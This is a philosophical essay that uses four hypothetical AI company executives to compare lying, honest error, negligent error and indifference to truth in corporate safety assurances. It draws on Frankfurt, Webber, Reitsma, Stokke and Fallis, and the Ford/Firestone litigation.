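# Indifference to truth in corporate safety assurances, compared with lying and honest error

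## What separates a lie, an honest mistake and a statement made without caring whether it is true

A safety assurance is a statement by a company or its leader that a product or activity is safe, or that its risks are under control. Drug makers, airlines and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models all give such assurances. When an assurance turns out to be false, people tend to argue over whether the speaker lied or made a mistake. In *On bullshit* (1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another possibility, that the speaker did not care whether the statement was true. He called such speech "bullshit" and gave this ordinary word a fairly exact meaning. Philosophers have since argued about what the word covers and whether such speech is worse than lying.

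In a hypothetical case, four executives at four AI companies each say "our model is safe to release". All four models are equally dangerous. The first executive has read the test results, which show that the model failed. The second relied on careful tests that had a hidden flaw. The third skimmed a summary of the tests and came away believing that the model was safe. The fourth has read nothing. She made the statement because her company had announced a launch date and the launch required someone to say the model was safe, and she would have said so whatever the tests showed.

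All four executives make the same false statement, so they must differ in what each believed, what she did to find out whether it was true, and why she spoke.

### Lies and errors

The first executive lied. A lie is an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a slightly narrower traditional definition, which also requires the speaker to address the statement to another person and intend that person to believe it. Philosophers have disputed each of these conditions, especially the intention to deceive, but this executive meets them all.

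On the traditional definition, a statement can be a lie even if it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards catch him. Ibbieta lied on the traditional definition. Some philosophers also require the statement to be false, and they would have to say that he only tried to lie. Someone who says something false but believes it has not lied.

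So the second and third executives are not liars, because both believed what they said. They differ in the care they took. An honest error is a false assertion that the speaker believes after taking reasonable care to check it, and a negligent error is one that the speaker believes without having taken that care. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues, according to a review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Accuracy is the habit of investigating and weighing the evidence before believing something. Sincerity is the habit of telling others what one believes. The first executive may have been accurate in forming her view of the model but was insincere about it, while the third was sincere but inaccurate.

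The second executive showed both virtues and was still wrong. The reviewer gives a good parallel while making a different objection to Williams. A member of some early human society looks as carefully as anyone could and shouts that a bear is coming. It turns out to be an enemy in a bear suit, but nobody would blame the person who shouted.

The New York Review of Books, also writing about Williams, describes Accuracy as a disposition to do our utmost, "within reasonable limits", to have the best evidence and weigh it impartially, but this description does not specify the limits. *Bullshit, trust, and evidence* (Briciu, 2021) argues that how much evidence a speaker needs depends on the subject matter and the standards implicit in the conversation. A glance at a summary might be enough for a remark about next quarter's office move, but it is hardly enough for a statement that a model will not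 hurt anyone. The third executive went wrong because she never found out whether the summary supported what she took from it, not because she delegated. The second executive also relied on other people's work, which the head of a large company can hardly avoid. The difference between honest and negligent error is one of degree, and some executives will be borderline cases.

### The executive who read nothing

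The fourth executive's fault is indifference to truth, which means saying something for reasons that do not depend on whether it is true. None of the earlier descriptions fits her. She did not lie, because she did not believe that the model was unsafe. It would also be odd to say that she made an error about the tests, because she was, in Frankfurt's phrase, "not even trying" to learn what they showed. A safety assurance given in this way is an indifferent assurance.

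In *Bullshit Assertion*, Kotzee (2019) sorts speakers by what they believe. A person who asserts something properly believes it and wants the hearer to believe it. A liar believes one thing and asserts the opposite. A bullshitter has no belief either way and makes the assertion with an aim other than being believed, typically to make an impression. The fourth executive differs from Kotzee's bullshitter because she wants the public to believe that the model is safe, since the launch depends on it. She can still count as a bullshitter under a definition by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, which Stokke and Fallis (2025) report in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*. Under that definition, a speaker can bullshit either by not primarily aiming to make the hearer believe something, or by aiming to make the hearer believe something about which the speaker has no belief.

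The third and fourth executives both spoke confidently without studying the evidence. They differ in what they would have done if the first line of the summary had reported a failure. The third would have read it and held back, because her statement rested on a belief, however badly formed. The fourth would have made the statement anyway, because it was based on the launch date. Kotzee defends the same distinction with the example of a man who has done some light reading on the internet and earnestly declares that a certain device is the best hope for cold fusion power within ten years. Kotzee argues that the man is poorly informed but not bullshitting, and that a definition that counted every assertion made without evidence as bullshit would wrongly include people who are merely ignorant or naive.

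Real speakers can be harder to classify. Briciu borrows a case from Stokke in which Lisa, excited about a fishing trip with friends, exclaims that the fishing at the lake is outstanding, though she has no evidence of what it is like. Perhaps she believes it in the moment. An enthusiastic founder talking about a new model may be much like Lisa.

One reason not to define indifference as the absence of belief is that hardly any company leader has no opinion of the company's own product. The fourth executive may well have a vague, comfortable feeling that the model is fine. Stokke and Fallis propose instead that a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would make the statement for the same reasons whether she believed it true or false. Such a speaker can hold a belief, even a correct one, and still be "only accidentally truthful". On this definition, the fourth executive's feeling makes no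 difference, because it is not why she spoke. Establishing why she spoke is a separate and harder problem for anyone else.

If indifference is defined by a speaker's reasons, someone can lie and be indifferent to the truth at the same time. Stokke and Fallis compare two liars. Jerry does not want to go out, so he tells a friend that he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a man who is going to Chicago, so she tells him that it is always raining there, which she believes to be false. If Jerry had been having dinner with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. Louise would have mentioned the rain only to sell the umbrella, even if she had believed in it. Stokke and Fallis tentatively suggest that Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying. The first executive could be like either of them. She may have hidden bad results but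 would have reported good ones honestly, or she may have known the results without ever caring about them. Frankfurt later accepted that advertisers can be in Louise's position. To compare lying with indifference, we need cases that involve only one of them, so we will assume that the first executive lies as Jerry does and that the fourth has no belief that her model is dangerous.

Now suppose that all four models had in fact been safe, and that the failed tests which the first executive read were themselves mistaken.

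| Executive | Model unsafe | Model safe |
|---|---|---|
| First: read the failed tests | Lie | Still a lie, on the traditional definition |
| Second: relied on careful tests | Honest error | True and well founded |
| Third: skimmed a summary | Negligent error | No error, though the same lack of care |
| Fourth: read nothing, would have said it anyway | Indifference to truth | The same indifference, and a lucky result |

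Both kinds of error require a false statement, but lying and indifference do not, because they concern how the speaker came to make the statement. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still a fake because of how it was made. Anyone who judges assurances only by how things turn out will catch some of the errors, but will find no fault with an executive who gave ten assurances without caring whether they were true and was lucky each time.

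In Frankfurt's sense, a speaker bullshits only if she is indifferent to the truth of what she says and hides that indifference. Webber (2013) points out in *Liar!* that people who tell stories or jokes also disregard the truth of what they say, but deceive nobody because they do not present it as information. An executive who said "I haven't seen the tests, but I'm hopeful" would be in a similar position, since her hearers would know that she had not checked. The fourth executive gives no such warning and says flatly, as head of the company that tested the model, that it is safe.

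### Why a safety assurance differs from an ordinary remark

Her position matters because her company ran the tests and holds the results. When she calls the model safe, people assume that she has looked at those results or asked someone who has. Some philosophers think that every assertion commits the speaker to its truth. Charles Fried, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, held that to assert something is to promise implicitly that it is true, and to invite belief based more on that promise than on the evidence. A safety assurance is meant to let others stop worrying, so this account fits it rather well, though it can sound too solemn for casual talk. The fourth executive makes the promise without any basis for it. She also works under the conditions in which Frankfurt expected bullshit to flourish, where people must speak about more than they know. Reporters,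 investors and legislators ask the head of an AI company about safety far more often than she can read a test report.

Most people who hear a company's safety assurance cannot check it. Louise's customer can look up the weather in Chicago, but a member of the public cannot rerun a company's tests on a model it has not released, and even an outside expert usually needs the company's permission and help. When hearers cannot check an assurance, it is only as reliable as the speaker is careful and honest.

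The risk may also fall on people who never heard the assurance. Under the traditional definition of lying, a speaker can lie to a general audience, as in a television commercial, but not to someone she does not address. Suppose a criminal uses the fourth executive's model to harm a man who has never heard of her or the model. He has a serious complaint, but it must be about the danger she released or about other people who became less careful because of what she said, since she cannot have misled him. An account of indifferent assurances that dealt only with the deception of hearers would leave out his complaint.

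### Two questions and four views

The literature on lying separates questions of definition from questions of morality. Here, the first question is whether the fourth executive's assurance is a distinct kind of wrong, and the second is how bad it is, especially compared with the first executive's lie. A person could hold that indifference differs from lying and is milder, that it differs and is worse, or that it doesn't differ at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for Thomas Carson, it is enough for lying that the speaker doesn't believe the statement is true, and that Seana Shiffrin also counts people as lying when they assert without qualification something they neither believe nor disbelieve. If they are right, the fourth executive is lying, but how bad her lie is would remain open, because lies vary widely in seriousness.

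Any ranking must also compare cases with equal stakes. Webber remarks that bullshit medical advice is worse than a lie told to keep a surprise party secret, but this does not show that bullshit is generally worse than lying. The four executives make the same statement about equally dangerous models so that only their states of mind and how careful they were can affect the ranking.

There are four main views on how wrong indifference to truth is compared with lying. Frankfurt held that it is worse, because a bullshitter, unlike a liar, pays no attention to the truth. Webber holds that bullshit assertion deserves less condemnation than lying, and some would go further and call much of it harmless. A third view treats the indifferent assurance as a form of fraud, as bad as a lie, since the speaker vouches for something she does not believe she knows. On the fourth view, which Briciu's account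 of bullshit as carelessness toward evidence could support, the wrong is reassuring people without adequate evidence, whatever the speaker's attitude to the truth. The third executive would then be at fault as well as the fourth.

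## The view that indifference to truth is worse than lying

Frankfurt wrote *On bullshit* as a journal essay, and Princeton University Press published it as a small book in 2005. Most of it tries to define bullshit. His claim that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth" than lying comes near the end and takes up only a few paragraphs. The claim depends on his definition, which later critics have often focused on.

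### How Frankfurt arrives at his definition

Frankfurt begins with humbug, a more polite word than bullshit. The philosopher Max Black defined it as deceptive misrepresentation, "short of lying", of somebody's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes. Frankfurt tests this definition on a Fourth of July orator who says that the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, gave mankind a new beginning. The orator wants his audience to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country. He does not much care what they believe about American history, and he is not lying, because he is not trying to make them believe anything about it that he thinks is false. A founder who opens every speech by saying that her company exists to protect humanity may be doing much the same thing.

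Black's definition fits the orator well, but Frankfurt thinks it misses the central point. He finds that point in an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out when he called. She croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted and told her she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the story hard to believe and suspects that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but he assumes it is accurate for the sake of the argument.

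On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected because Pascal described her feelings very specifically without caring whether the description was correct. She was not lying, since she really did feel bad, and she had not made a careless slip while trying to be accurate. Frankfurt regards such "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit. He also calls Wittgenstein's reaction absurdly intolerant, which seems right, as nobody was going to rely on Pascal's remark about the dog. Because her indifference did no harm, the anecdote cannot show that this attitude is worse than lying.

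Frankfurt then argues that bullshit is more like a bluff than a lie, because bluffing is a matter of fakery more than falsity. The fourth executive, who called her model safe without reading any test results, is like a poker player who bets without looking at her cards but acts as if she had. Her model may turn out to be safe, just as the player's cards may be good.

A man who lies about having twenty dollars in his pocket deceives his listener about both the pocket's contents and his own belief about them. A bullshitter need not do either, but according to Frankfurt he must hide "what he is up to". He pretends to be trying to report the facts, when he is trying neither to report them nor to conceal them. Suppose the fourth executive's model happens to be safe and she vaguely feels that it is. Her listeners then end up with true beliefs about the model and her opinion of it. They are still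 wrong about what she was doing, because they think she was passing on test results when she was trying to get a launch approved.

Bullshit can be written with great care. Frankfurt takes some of his clearest examples from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. A safety statement could go through a dozen drafts and still be bullshit if the drafters considered only how it would sound.

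### The argument for "a greater enemy of the truth"

In a novel by Eric Ambler, a character remembers his father's advice never to tell a lie "when you can bullshit your way through". Frankfurt uses this advice to bring out how much work a lie involves. A liar has to place one falsehood at a particular point among the things people believe, and it has to fit the truths around it. A bullshitter can make up the surroundings as well. Laid out in steps, the argument that Frankfurt builds on this contrast runs roughly as follows:

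1. A liar must think she knows the truth, and she has to design an effective lie around it.
2. A liar therefore pays attention to the facts, as an honest speaker does, though she uses them to mislead.
3. An indifferent speaker pays no attention to the facts, except where they help her get away with what she says.
4. Someone who often makes assertions without attending to the facts may lose the habit of attending to them.
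5. Lying does not weaken this habit in the same way.
6. Ignoring the truth, or losing the habit of noticing it, is worse for the truth than knowingly opposing it.
7. So bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are.

Frankfurt does not state premise 6, but the conclusion does not follow without something like it. Premises 1 to 3 describe the speaker's state of mind when she speaks, and premises 4 and 5 describe what happens to her character if she makes a habit of it. No premise concerns harm to her listeners. In *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, the philosopher Regan Reitsma (2025) says that a reader might have expected a moral argument here. He instead finds an argument mainly about imprudence, in which habitual bullshitting makes the bullshitter stupider, though he allows that her false beliefs may also hurt other people.

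It is also unclear how much the argument depends on the habit. Frankfurt gives his ranking right after saying that the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth at all, so he may think that premises 3 and 6 are enough. But then Pascal's remark about the dog would be a greater enemy of the truth than a serious lie, which is hard to accept. The argument is more plausible as a claim about people who bullshit regularly. Frankfurt gives this reading some support when he says that the advice in Ambler's novel recommends a whole program of bullshit rather than a single instance.

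Even then, being an enemy of the truth is different from wronging someone, and Frankfurt never explicitly says in the essay that bullshitting is morally worse than lying. Anyone who judges the fourth executive to be morally worse than the first, who lied about failed tests, has to connect the fourth executive's inattention to what happens to other people.

One argument for this view starts from Frankfurt's discussion of St. Augustine, who sorted lies into eight types and thought that people tell only one of them purely for the pleasure of deceiving. Few people lie for that reason. Frankfurt says that most of us treat the falsity of a statement as a reason not to make it, even if other reasons easily outweigh it, while a bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. Suppose the tests had shown something much worse, such as that the model would help anyone who asked to make a nerve agent.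 The first executive, knowing this, might decide that the launch is not worth it. The fourth executive would say exactly what she said before, because she has not read the results. Bad enough news may stop a liar, but it can't stop an indifferent speaker who never learns of it, even if she would have stopped at the same point.

### A leader who reassures the public for years

The difference between lying and indifference should grow with time. Suppose two people each run an AI company for ten years and give a safety assurance with every release. One lies whenever the tests go badly, and the other doesn't care whether her assurances are true. The liar has to read the results and remember what she has covered up so that her later statements fit. She could use what she knows to delay the worst model, quietly order repairs or one day confess.

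The other leader never reads the results. In the first year she may feel slightly uneasy about this, but by the fifth she no longer thinks to ask for them. If a model fails in a new and dangerous way in the ninth year, she will not find out from the tests. This connects Premise 4 to harm to others, because a leader who reads the test results helps protect the public from dangerous models.

But the liar's knowledge protects people only if she sometimes acts on it. If she releases every failed model anyway, the people they hurt gain nothing from her having read the report. They could fairly say she treated them worse than the indifferent leader would have, since she knew what she was exposing them to. Which leader does more harm therefore depends on how often a liar's knowledge changes her decisions, and Frankfurt's essay doesn't address that.

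Reitsma doubts that the habit forms, or at least that it spreads. He distinguishes local indifference, which concerns one subject, from global indifference, which affects everything a person believes. His example is Edwina, who works on a television commercial for a weight-loss pill and has never wondered whether the pill is safe. She could still be an expert on German Romantic poetry. She also carefully studies what her audience is willing to believe, because she could not sell the pill otherwise. Reitsma concludes that bullshitters have a strong incentive to stay in touch with reality, and he calls Frankfurt's prediction far-fetched.

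This is a good objection to the idea that bullshitting ruins a person's judgement in general, but it is weaker against the argument about company leaders. A chief executive who closely follows her revenue, rivals and opinion polls may have lost the habit of looking at safety results. Her inattention is then limited to safety, but that is what her assurances are about, so Frankfurt's worry still applies to her.

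Reitsma also points out that pure indifference is hard to keep up under questioning. If someone asks Edwina whether she has made sure the pill is safe, she will probably notice that she has read no medical studies. She must then admit it, dodge the question or lie. People in public life face such questions all the time, so the second leader is likely to have told some lies by her tenth year. Reitsma thinks most effective deceivers mix lying with bullshitting, and that it often makes little sense to ask which did more harm. In this leader's case, though, the lies would be about whether she had checked. Telling them would teach her nothing about the model, and she could keep telling them for years without opening a test report.

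### Why people speak about more than they know

Frankfurt says there is a great deal of bullshit but does not claim that it has become more common. He attributes it mainly to the pressure to speak about more than one knows, which he thinks makes bullshit "unavoidable". He mentions public figures, as well as ordinary citizens who think that living in a democracy obliges them to have an opinion about everything.

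This seems to fit a chief executive when a legislator asks her whether the company's future models could cause a disaster that kills millions of people. Nobody knows the answer with any confidence. She has perhaps a minute to reply, and she cannot easily say nothing, because people will read something into her silence. If she says the risk is under control, she has probably claimed more than she or her staff could know.

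Frankfurt's explanation fits her case less well than it seems to. "Unavoidable" is too strong, because she could say that she does not know, or that her company has tested for some dangers and not for others, even if that answer might be embarrassing or expensive. The explanation also accounts for ignorance better than it accounts for indifference. Suppose two executives are equally ignorant about catastrophic risk. One gives an honest guess that she would revise on hearing a good argument, while the other says whatever will end the questioning. Both are asked for more than they know, so their lack of knowledge cannot explain why only the second is bullshitting.

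The explanation is weaker still when the question is whether a particular model passed its tests. The executive could easily get the results from her company, so if she doesn't know them, she hasn't tried to find out. She is closer to Frankfurt's advertisers, who know enough about the product but choose their words to sell it. This commercial motive probably explains more indifferent assurances about existing products than the pressure to talk about the unknown does.

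Frankfurt also offers a deeper cause, the spread of doubt about whether anyone can know how things really are. He thinks that people who lose confidence in getting the facts right turn to being sincere, and try to give an honest picture of themselves instead of an accurate picture of the world. He rejects this because he sees no reason to think that we know ourselves better than we know other things, and he ends the essay by declaring that "sincerity itself is bullshit". It is easy to imagine executives making the same substitution in hearings, though it would be a stretch to blame philosophical scepticism for what they say. An executive who answers a question about catastrophic risk by saying how much she worries about it, and how she thinks of her own children, may mean every word, but she has described herself and told the legislator nothing more about the risk.

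### Speakers who take care to say nothing false

The philosopher Thomas Carson objects that Frankfurt is wrong about the essence of bullshit, because some bullshitters are very careful to say only true things. Briciu quotes a case from Carson's 2010 book *Lying and Deception* that comes close to this. Carson imagines teaching at a university that is very intolerant of atheists, where an administrator asks him whether a friend and colleague is an atheist. The friend is, and Carson does not want to harm him but fears being caught in a lie, so he replies that as a boy the friend always went to church and loved singing Christmas carols.

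In Carson's version the story about the carols is untrue, so the speaker is lying. The objection is clearer if we suppose that the friend really did sing carols. The speaker then chose his words partly because they are true, and would have chosen others if they had been false. He is therefore not indifferent to their truth, yet many people would call his answer bullshit.

*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) calls cases of this kind "truth-tracking" bullshit and argues that the best-known philosophical accounts fail to cover them. It mentions graphs that are literally true but present the data deceptively. Similarly, a company's lawyers might count the tests and then approve the sentence "we ran more than two hundred safety tests on this model." The sentence would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a reporter who had asked whether the model passed.

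Briciu would not call such answers bullshit. He regards evasion as a different kind of misleading speech, in which the speaker gives an irrelevant reply and lets the hearer draw a conclusion from it, though he accepts that neither side has a decisive argument. Whether these answers count as bullshit matters less here than whether they are worse than lies. The lawyers who counted the tests had to keep track of the facts as closely as any liar does. Premises 3 and 4 do not apply to them, so Frankfurt has given no reason to think that they are greater enemies of the truth than liars are.

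In 2017 Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke proposed a different definition of bullshitting, in which the speaker is indifferent to the job of answering a question. They think of conversation as a cooperative inquiry, directed at any moment at a question that the speakers have openly or tacitly accepted, which they call the question under discussion. On their definition, which Briciu quotes, a speaker is bullshitting relative to a question if she contributes something as an answer to it but is concerned neither that it be an answer her evidence suggests is true nor that it be one her evidence suggests is false.

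Suppose a reporter asks an executive whether a new model passed its safety tests, and she replies, "Safety is our top priority." This doesn't answer the question, but many listeners will take it as a yes. Briciu argues that people can bullshit through what they imply. In his example, a woman is asked whether a man called Smith has a girlfriend. She has no idea but wants to seem knowledgeable, so she says that he has been visiting New York a lot. If we treat the executive's reply in the same way, whether her implied yes is bullshit depends on what she knows and wants.

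If the executive has not seen the test results and just wants the next question, she does not care whether "yes" is the true answer, so she is bullshitting on the 2017 definition. If she knows that the model failed and wants the reporter to believe that it passed, she does care which answer the reporter accepts. Stokke and Fallis recall that their 2017 account did not count a speaker who aims to get a false answer accepted as a bullshitter. They applied this to Louise, the umbrella seller, before tentatively changing their minds about her. On that account, an executive who hides a failure behind a slogan would be misleading the reporter without bullshitting. If she said "I can't discuss test results", she would be openly declining to answer.

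Whether the executive's assurance is evasive also depends on the question. If the reporter had asked what the company cares about most, "safety is our top priority" would have been a direct answer. It could still have been bullshit if the executive had never wondered whether it was true and would have said it whatever the company's spending and launch decisions showed. She can be indifferent in this way to the truth of a sentence that her lawyers would never bother to check as a statement of fact, and also use it to dodge a question about tests.

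According to Briciu, the 2017 definition counts Carson's evasive professor as a bullshitter because he is not interested in contributing to the inquiry. But the professor seems to want the administrator to conclude that his friend is not an atheist, which he knows is false, and that makes him look rather like Louise. The definition fits him better if he only wants the administrator to go away.

The new definition also weakens the case for Frankfurt's ranking. The argument that bullshitters lose the habit of attending to the facts no longer applies to all of them, because someone can be indifferent to answering a question while keeping careful track of the facts. Those who think evasive speakers are worse than liars need another reason, which might be that evasion is hard to expose. A leaked test report could have proved the executive wrong if she had said "it passed", but it could not disprove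 "safety is our top priority".

### Insinuation, proof and penalties

Reitsma thinks that Frankfurt confuses carelessness about whether one's statements are true with insinuation, in which a speaker leads people to a false belief without stating it. The commercial for the weight-loss pill suggests that scientists have found the pill safe and effective, though nobody in it says so. Edwina's colleagues Ed and Winnie know that nobody has shown this. All three take part in the same deceptive insinuation, but only Edwina is indifferent to whether it is true. Ed, for instance, would presumably not give the pill to his own children. If indifference is the essence of bullshit, then Ed's work on the commercial is not bullshit, and Reitsma sees no good reason to accept that conclusion.

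He also accuses Frankfurt of contradicting himself, but this charge seems mistaken. Frankfurt writes that producing bullshit "requires no" conviction about what is true, which suggests to Reitsma that indifference is optional. Frankfurt also says that indifference is the essence of bullshit, which would make it required. These claims are consistent if only belief is optional, because a speaker like the fourth executive may hold a belief that plays no part in why she speaks. Reitsma himself describes an orator who idly believes that God founded the United States but would not mind if it were false.

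He makes a more useful wider point, which is that several things Frankfurt says about bullshit are really true of insinuation. A person who insinuates can suggest the same falsehood in many ways and, when challenged, reply that she never said it. The fourth executive has no such defence about her model, because she said flatly that it was safe. But she also implied, without saying so, that she had looked at the evidence. This insinuation about herself is what Frankfurt had in mind when he wrote that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to.

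Reitsma holds that, to deter bad behaviour, it generally makes sense to punish wrongs more severely when they are harder to detect or prove. To prove a lie, an accuser needs to show what the speaker said and that the speaker knew it was false. To prove deceptive insinuation, the accuser must also show that the speaker meant to communicate something unsaid. Suppose that investigators can prove one lie in two but only one deceptive insinuation in ten. If the fine for a proven lie is $10 million, a liar pays $5 million on average. The fine for a proven insinuation would have to be $50 million to match that average.

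He makes this argument about insinuation, but it could also apply to indifference, since an accuser would have to show why the fourth executive spoke and what she would have said if the results had been different. Informal penalties are probably also too low to make up the difference. Frankfurt observes that people tend to shrug at bullshit where a lie would outrage them, but leaves the explanation "as an exercise for the reader". Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, argues that this tolerance lets bullshitters escape responsibility for what they say, and that it may depend on the context, the wording and the speaker's social position. The head of a well-known company might benefit from all three when she says something vague and hopeful at a product launch. But if Webber is right that bullshit deserves less condemnation than lying, some of the tolerance is justified.

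The penalty needed to deter an act is also a poor guide to how wrong the act is. A thief who steals at night is harder to catch than one who steals the same goods at noon, and a longer sentence might be needed to deter him, but he has not wronged the owner any more. Stiff penalties for offenses that are hard to prove also have a drawback, because investigators will sometimes get it wrong. An executive who made an honest error could face the $50 million fine, and others might respond by saying nothing about safety.

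Reitsma does give one reason that directly concerns blame. He thinks liars and bullshitters are equally responsible for making everyone more distrustful, but bullshitters are morally worse in one respect, because they also make people waste time and effort showing what the bullshitters did. When the subject is the safety of an AI model, those people would be reporters, regulators and outside researchers, who could have spent the time examining the model. This is a harm to others of the kind missing from Frankfurt's premises. It is probably small compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous model, which the first and fourth executives both did.

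## The view that indifference to truth is less bad than lying, or harmless

Frankfurt ranked bullshit by how little attention the speaker pays to the truth. Webber, a philosopher at Cardiff University, ranks it by how much people can still trust a speaker after catching her. On his account, people can no longer rely on anything a liar says once they catch her, but they can still rely a little on a bullshitter. He therefore ranks bullshit assertion as worse than misleading but less bad than lying.

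### What listeners can still trust

Webber starts by distinguishing stating something from implying it. A speaker who deliberately implies something false misleads without lying. An executive might do this by answering a question about test results with "safety is our top priority".

An implication works only because listeners assume the speaker is cooperating in the conversation, and a cooperative speaker would not normally state things she does not believe. So anyone who stops trusting a speaker's statements must also stop trusting her implications. But listeners can distrust her implications and still trust her statements, which Webber illustrates with a British television interview. The journalist Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, who had recently left office as Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard never said yes or no. By the end, viewers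 could see that he was trying to suggest the answer was not "yes", but also that he would rather look evasive than say something false. Webber thinks the interview arguably made Howard's plain statements more credible.

This matters to Webber because people depend on one another for information. They can still get information from a misleader by asking a direct question, or by asking whether there is anything else they should know, but neither question helps with a liar. If the boy who cried wolf had only hinted at wolves, he could still have told the villagers plainly when a real one came. In Webber's view, the victims of misleading had no real choice about drawing the false conclusion, because they had to assume that the speaker was cooperating, and he does not claim that they share the blame for it.

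To place bullshit on this scale, he first narrows it to assertions that the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves. On his account, a person who says what she believes to be false is a liar whatever her reasons, so Louise, who sold the umbrella, is simply a liar. Listeners can no longer assume that a bullshitter says only what she believes to be true, but they may still assume that she would not say what she believes to be false, because she has not done that.

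| What listeners have caught her doing | Can they trust what she implies? | Can they assume she believes what she states? | Can they assume she does not disbelieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit assertion | No | No | Yes |
| Lying | No | No | No |

Webber treats a speaker who only implies something, without caring whether it is true, like any other misleader. The executive who says that safety is her top priority without having seen the results would therefore be blamed least, provided she believes what she says. Webber also thinks that people will sometimes feel a need to deceive, whatever the rules are. Grading the blame pushes them towards less damaging kinds of deception, without requiring agreement on when deception is allowed.

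### What the remaining trust is worth

Whatever trust we can still place in a bullshitter may not be worth much. Suppose a company builds a hundred models, and twenty fail their safety tests. Its head reads one test report in ten and never says anything she believes to be false. On average, she will learn of two failures and won't call those models safe, but she will call the other eighteen safe. A liar who covered up every failure would call all twenty safe. The head's unwillingness to lie protects people only from the failures she happens to know about.

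The fourth executive lacks even this scruple, since she would have lied if someone had shown her the results. Webber says that catching someone in a bullshit assertion does not entitle listeners to drop the assumption that she would never knowingly state a falsehood. This is right if they know only that she had no belief about the matter. If they also learn that she spoke because of a launch date, they have some reason to expect that she would have said the same thing even if she had known the evidence was against it.

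His argument better fits someone who is willing to speak in ignorance but would not say what she believes to be false. Many people in companies are probably like this, if only because their lawyers have warned them about lying. For them the ranking seems right, at least as far as credibility goes.

It also gives them a reason to stay ignorant. An executive who suspects that the results are bad can stay in the milder category by not opening the report. Webber could consistently reply that people should blame her separately for refusing to look. But then the blame for an indifferent assurance would no longer depend only on how it affects her credibility, and she might deserve as much blame in total as if she had lied.

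### Asking "do you believe that?"

Webber's practical reason for thinking that bullshit does less damage is that listeners can challenge it. They should ask whether the speaker believes her claim, because if they ask whether it is true, she can answer with more bullshit. If she has no belief about it and says yes, she becomes a liar and loses credibility as one. Webber thinks this gives her good reason to admit that she was bullshitting, just as Howard had good reason to look evasive.

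Suppose a legislator asks the fourth executive this question at a hearing. She can escape it more easily than Webber allows, because she can answer by consulting her vague feeling about the model. If she decides on the spot that she does believe it is safe, she can say so without lying, but the legislator will have learned nothing about the tests.

If she lies about her own beliefs instead, she will be hard to catch. Cardiff University's *Poisonous Words*, a blog post about bullshit in public debate, points out that even when a claim seems ridiculous to outsiders, they struggle to know whether the speaker disbelieves it. The legislator would do better to ask what she has done. Somebody can check her answers to "Have you read the results?" and "How many tests did it fail?" against the company's records.

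Asking whether a speaker believes his own claim is less useful when he is a spokesperson. In February 2000 a Houston television station asked Ford about three rollover accidents involving Explorer sport-utility vehicles fitted with a type of Firestone tyre. A Ford public affairs manager replied that the company "strongly believes that the vehicle is extremely safe when operated properly". Investors later sued, and the case reached a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, as *In Re Ford Motor Company Securities Litigation* (2004). The manager had spoken about Ford's belief, not his own. If the reporter had asked whether he personally believed it, a truthful answer would have given her only one employee's opinion of the car.

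The court treated the manager's remark as an opinion, even though he had also cited government data on the Explorer. Under the rule it applied, investors could sue over an opinion only if the speaker did not believe it and it was not well grounded in fact. An executive with no belief either way would seem to meet the first condition. But the investors had alleged no facts showing disbelief, and their claim failed. Webber is writing about reputation, which can suffer without proof that would satisfy a court, but the threat he relies on is weak if hardly anyone can show that a speaker did not believe what she said.

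A written statement is even harder to challenge, because nobody is there to answer questions. On 1 August 2000, when safety groups were calling for a recall of the Explorers that had these tyres, Firestone announced that "the objective data clearly reinforces our belief" that its tyres were safe and of high quality. The company had in effect answered Webber's question before anyone could ask it. A reporter who asked the press office for more would probably have received another statement.

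### Assurances about catastrophic risk

Webber ranks kinds of deception with everything else equal, and accepts that a particular act may be wrong for other reasons, including its consequences. An indifferent assurance about a model that could help someone start a pandemic is much more like his example of bullshit medical advice than like a lie about a surprise party.

He also says that a lie about something important damages the liar's credibility more widely than a trivial one. If so, a lie about catastrophic risk should damage it more than almost any other. But credibility matters mainly because people will need to consult the speaker again. If the model does start a pandemic, the pandemic will harm survivors more than not knowing whether to believe the company's next announcement.

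The first executive is still worse than the fourth on Webber's ranking, but the difference is small compared with the danger of the models both called safe. The difference matters more for the many assurances that do not end in disaster, because regulators and the public use those assurances to decide whom to believe next time.

The ranking has an odd result when nobody knows how large a risk is. A leader cannot lie about the chance of a catastrophe unless she believes her statement is false, and she may have no settled belief about it. Much of what company leaders say about the gravest risks would then belong in Webber's milder category only because they do not know enough to lie. People can infer something about a speaker's credibility from this classification, but very little about how much they should mind what she said.

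### The claim that nobody is deceived

A stronger view is that routine reassurance does no harm, because everyone has learned to ignore it. An invented example in the philosopher Florian Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* makes this view attractive. Bob has an illness that gives him very good days and very bad ones, and people constantly ask him how he is. Tired of answering seriously, he always says "fine" without much thought. Cova thinks it would be strange to call this bullshitting, and he uses the example against Stokke and Fallis's 2017 definition, which he thinks would count Bob as a bullshitter. Cova does not say that Bob deceives nobody, but this seems likely, since Bob's friends presumably know his habit and learn nothing from the word.

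On this view, a chief executive who says "we take safety very seriously" is in Bob's position. Reporters expect her to say it, and they would write the same article if she hadn't. If that is right, she is hardly bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense either, because she has not managed to hide what she is doing.

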